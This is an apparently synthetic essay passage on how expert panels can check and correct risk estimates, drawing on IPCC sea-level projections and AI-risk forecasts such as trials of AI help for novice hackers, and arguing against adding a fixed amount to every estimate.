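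Panels can learn more by scoring parts of an estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model with trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with and without help from an AI system. Suppose the model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of success at one step from 10 to 30 per cent. If a trial of several hundred people finds that the chance rises to 12 or 60 per cent instead, the panel can correct a clear error without waiting for a catastrophe. The trial would not test the steps that involve real victims or determined attackers.

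Scoring may also tempt a panel to make only vague statements or to forecast easy things. But it has one advantage for an author worried about raising a false alarm. Caviola and colleagues found that when a danger did not materialise, people blamed a warner less and trusted her more if she had said how unlikely it was.

### Why not raise every estimate?

If assessments tend to run low, a panel could quickly adjust for it by adding a fixed amount to every estimate it publishes, but the climate record shows that this would seldom be reliable. Adding 1 mm a year to the IPCC's 2001 sea-level projection would have fixed it almost exactly. Adding the same amount to the 2013 projection for 2007 to 2022 would have raised it from 4.0 mm a year to 5.0, further above the 3.7 that satellites measured.

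The error can vary even within a single estimate. In the invented example of a panel that left out one process of ice loss, the median was 2 cm too low and the 95th percentile 39 cm too low. Adding 39 cm to both would correct the 95th percentile but make the median 37 cm too high. Fixed additions work even less well for probabilities. Adding five percentage points raises a 50 per cent chance by a tenth but makes a 0.1 per cent chance 51 times as large.

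Readers may also be adjusting the published figures already. Suppose the panel believes a danger has a 5 per cent chance and publishes 10 to be safe. An official who has heard that panels understate might double it to 20, while one who thinks panels exaggerate might halve it to 5. Neither official knows what the panel believed. Regional panels similarly misread the allowance in the IPCC's 2013 sea-level range.

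A standing rule also makes overstatement harder to challenge. A panel member who thought an estimate was too high would be told that panels always err on the low side, and her evidence would count for less than the rule. The rule would have weak support in AI, because the forecasts known to have been too low were about AI's progress, not its harms.

A panel can still correct a particular number when it knows why the number is wrong. For example, if a measurement of the software tasks that AI can complete is out of date, the panel can publish it with an adjusted figure and the assumed trend, so that readers can undo the adjustment if they learn that progress has slowed.
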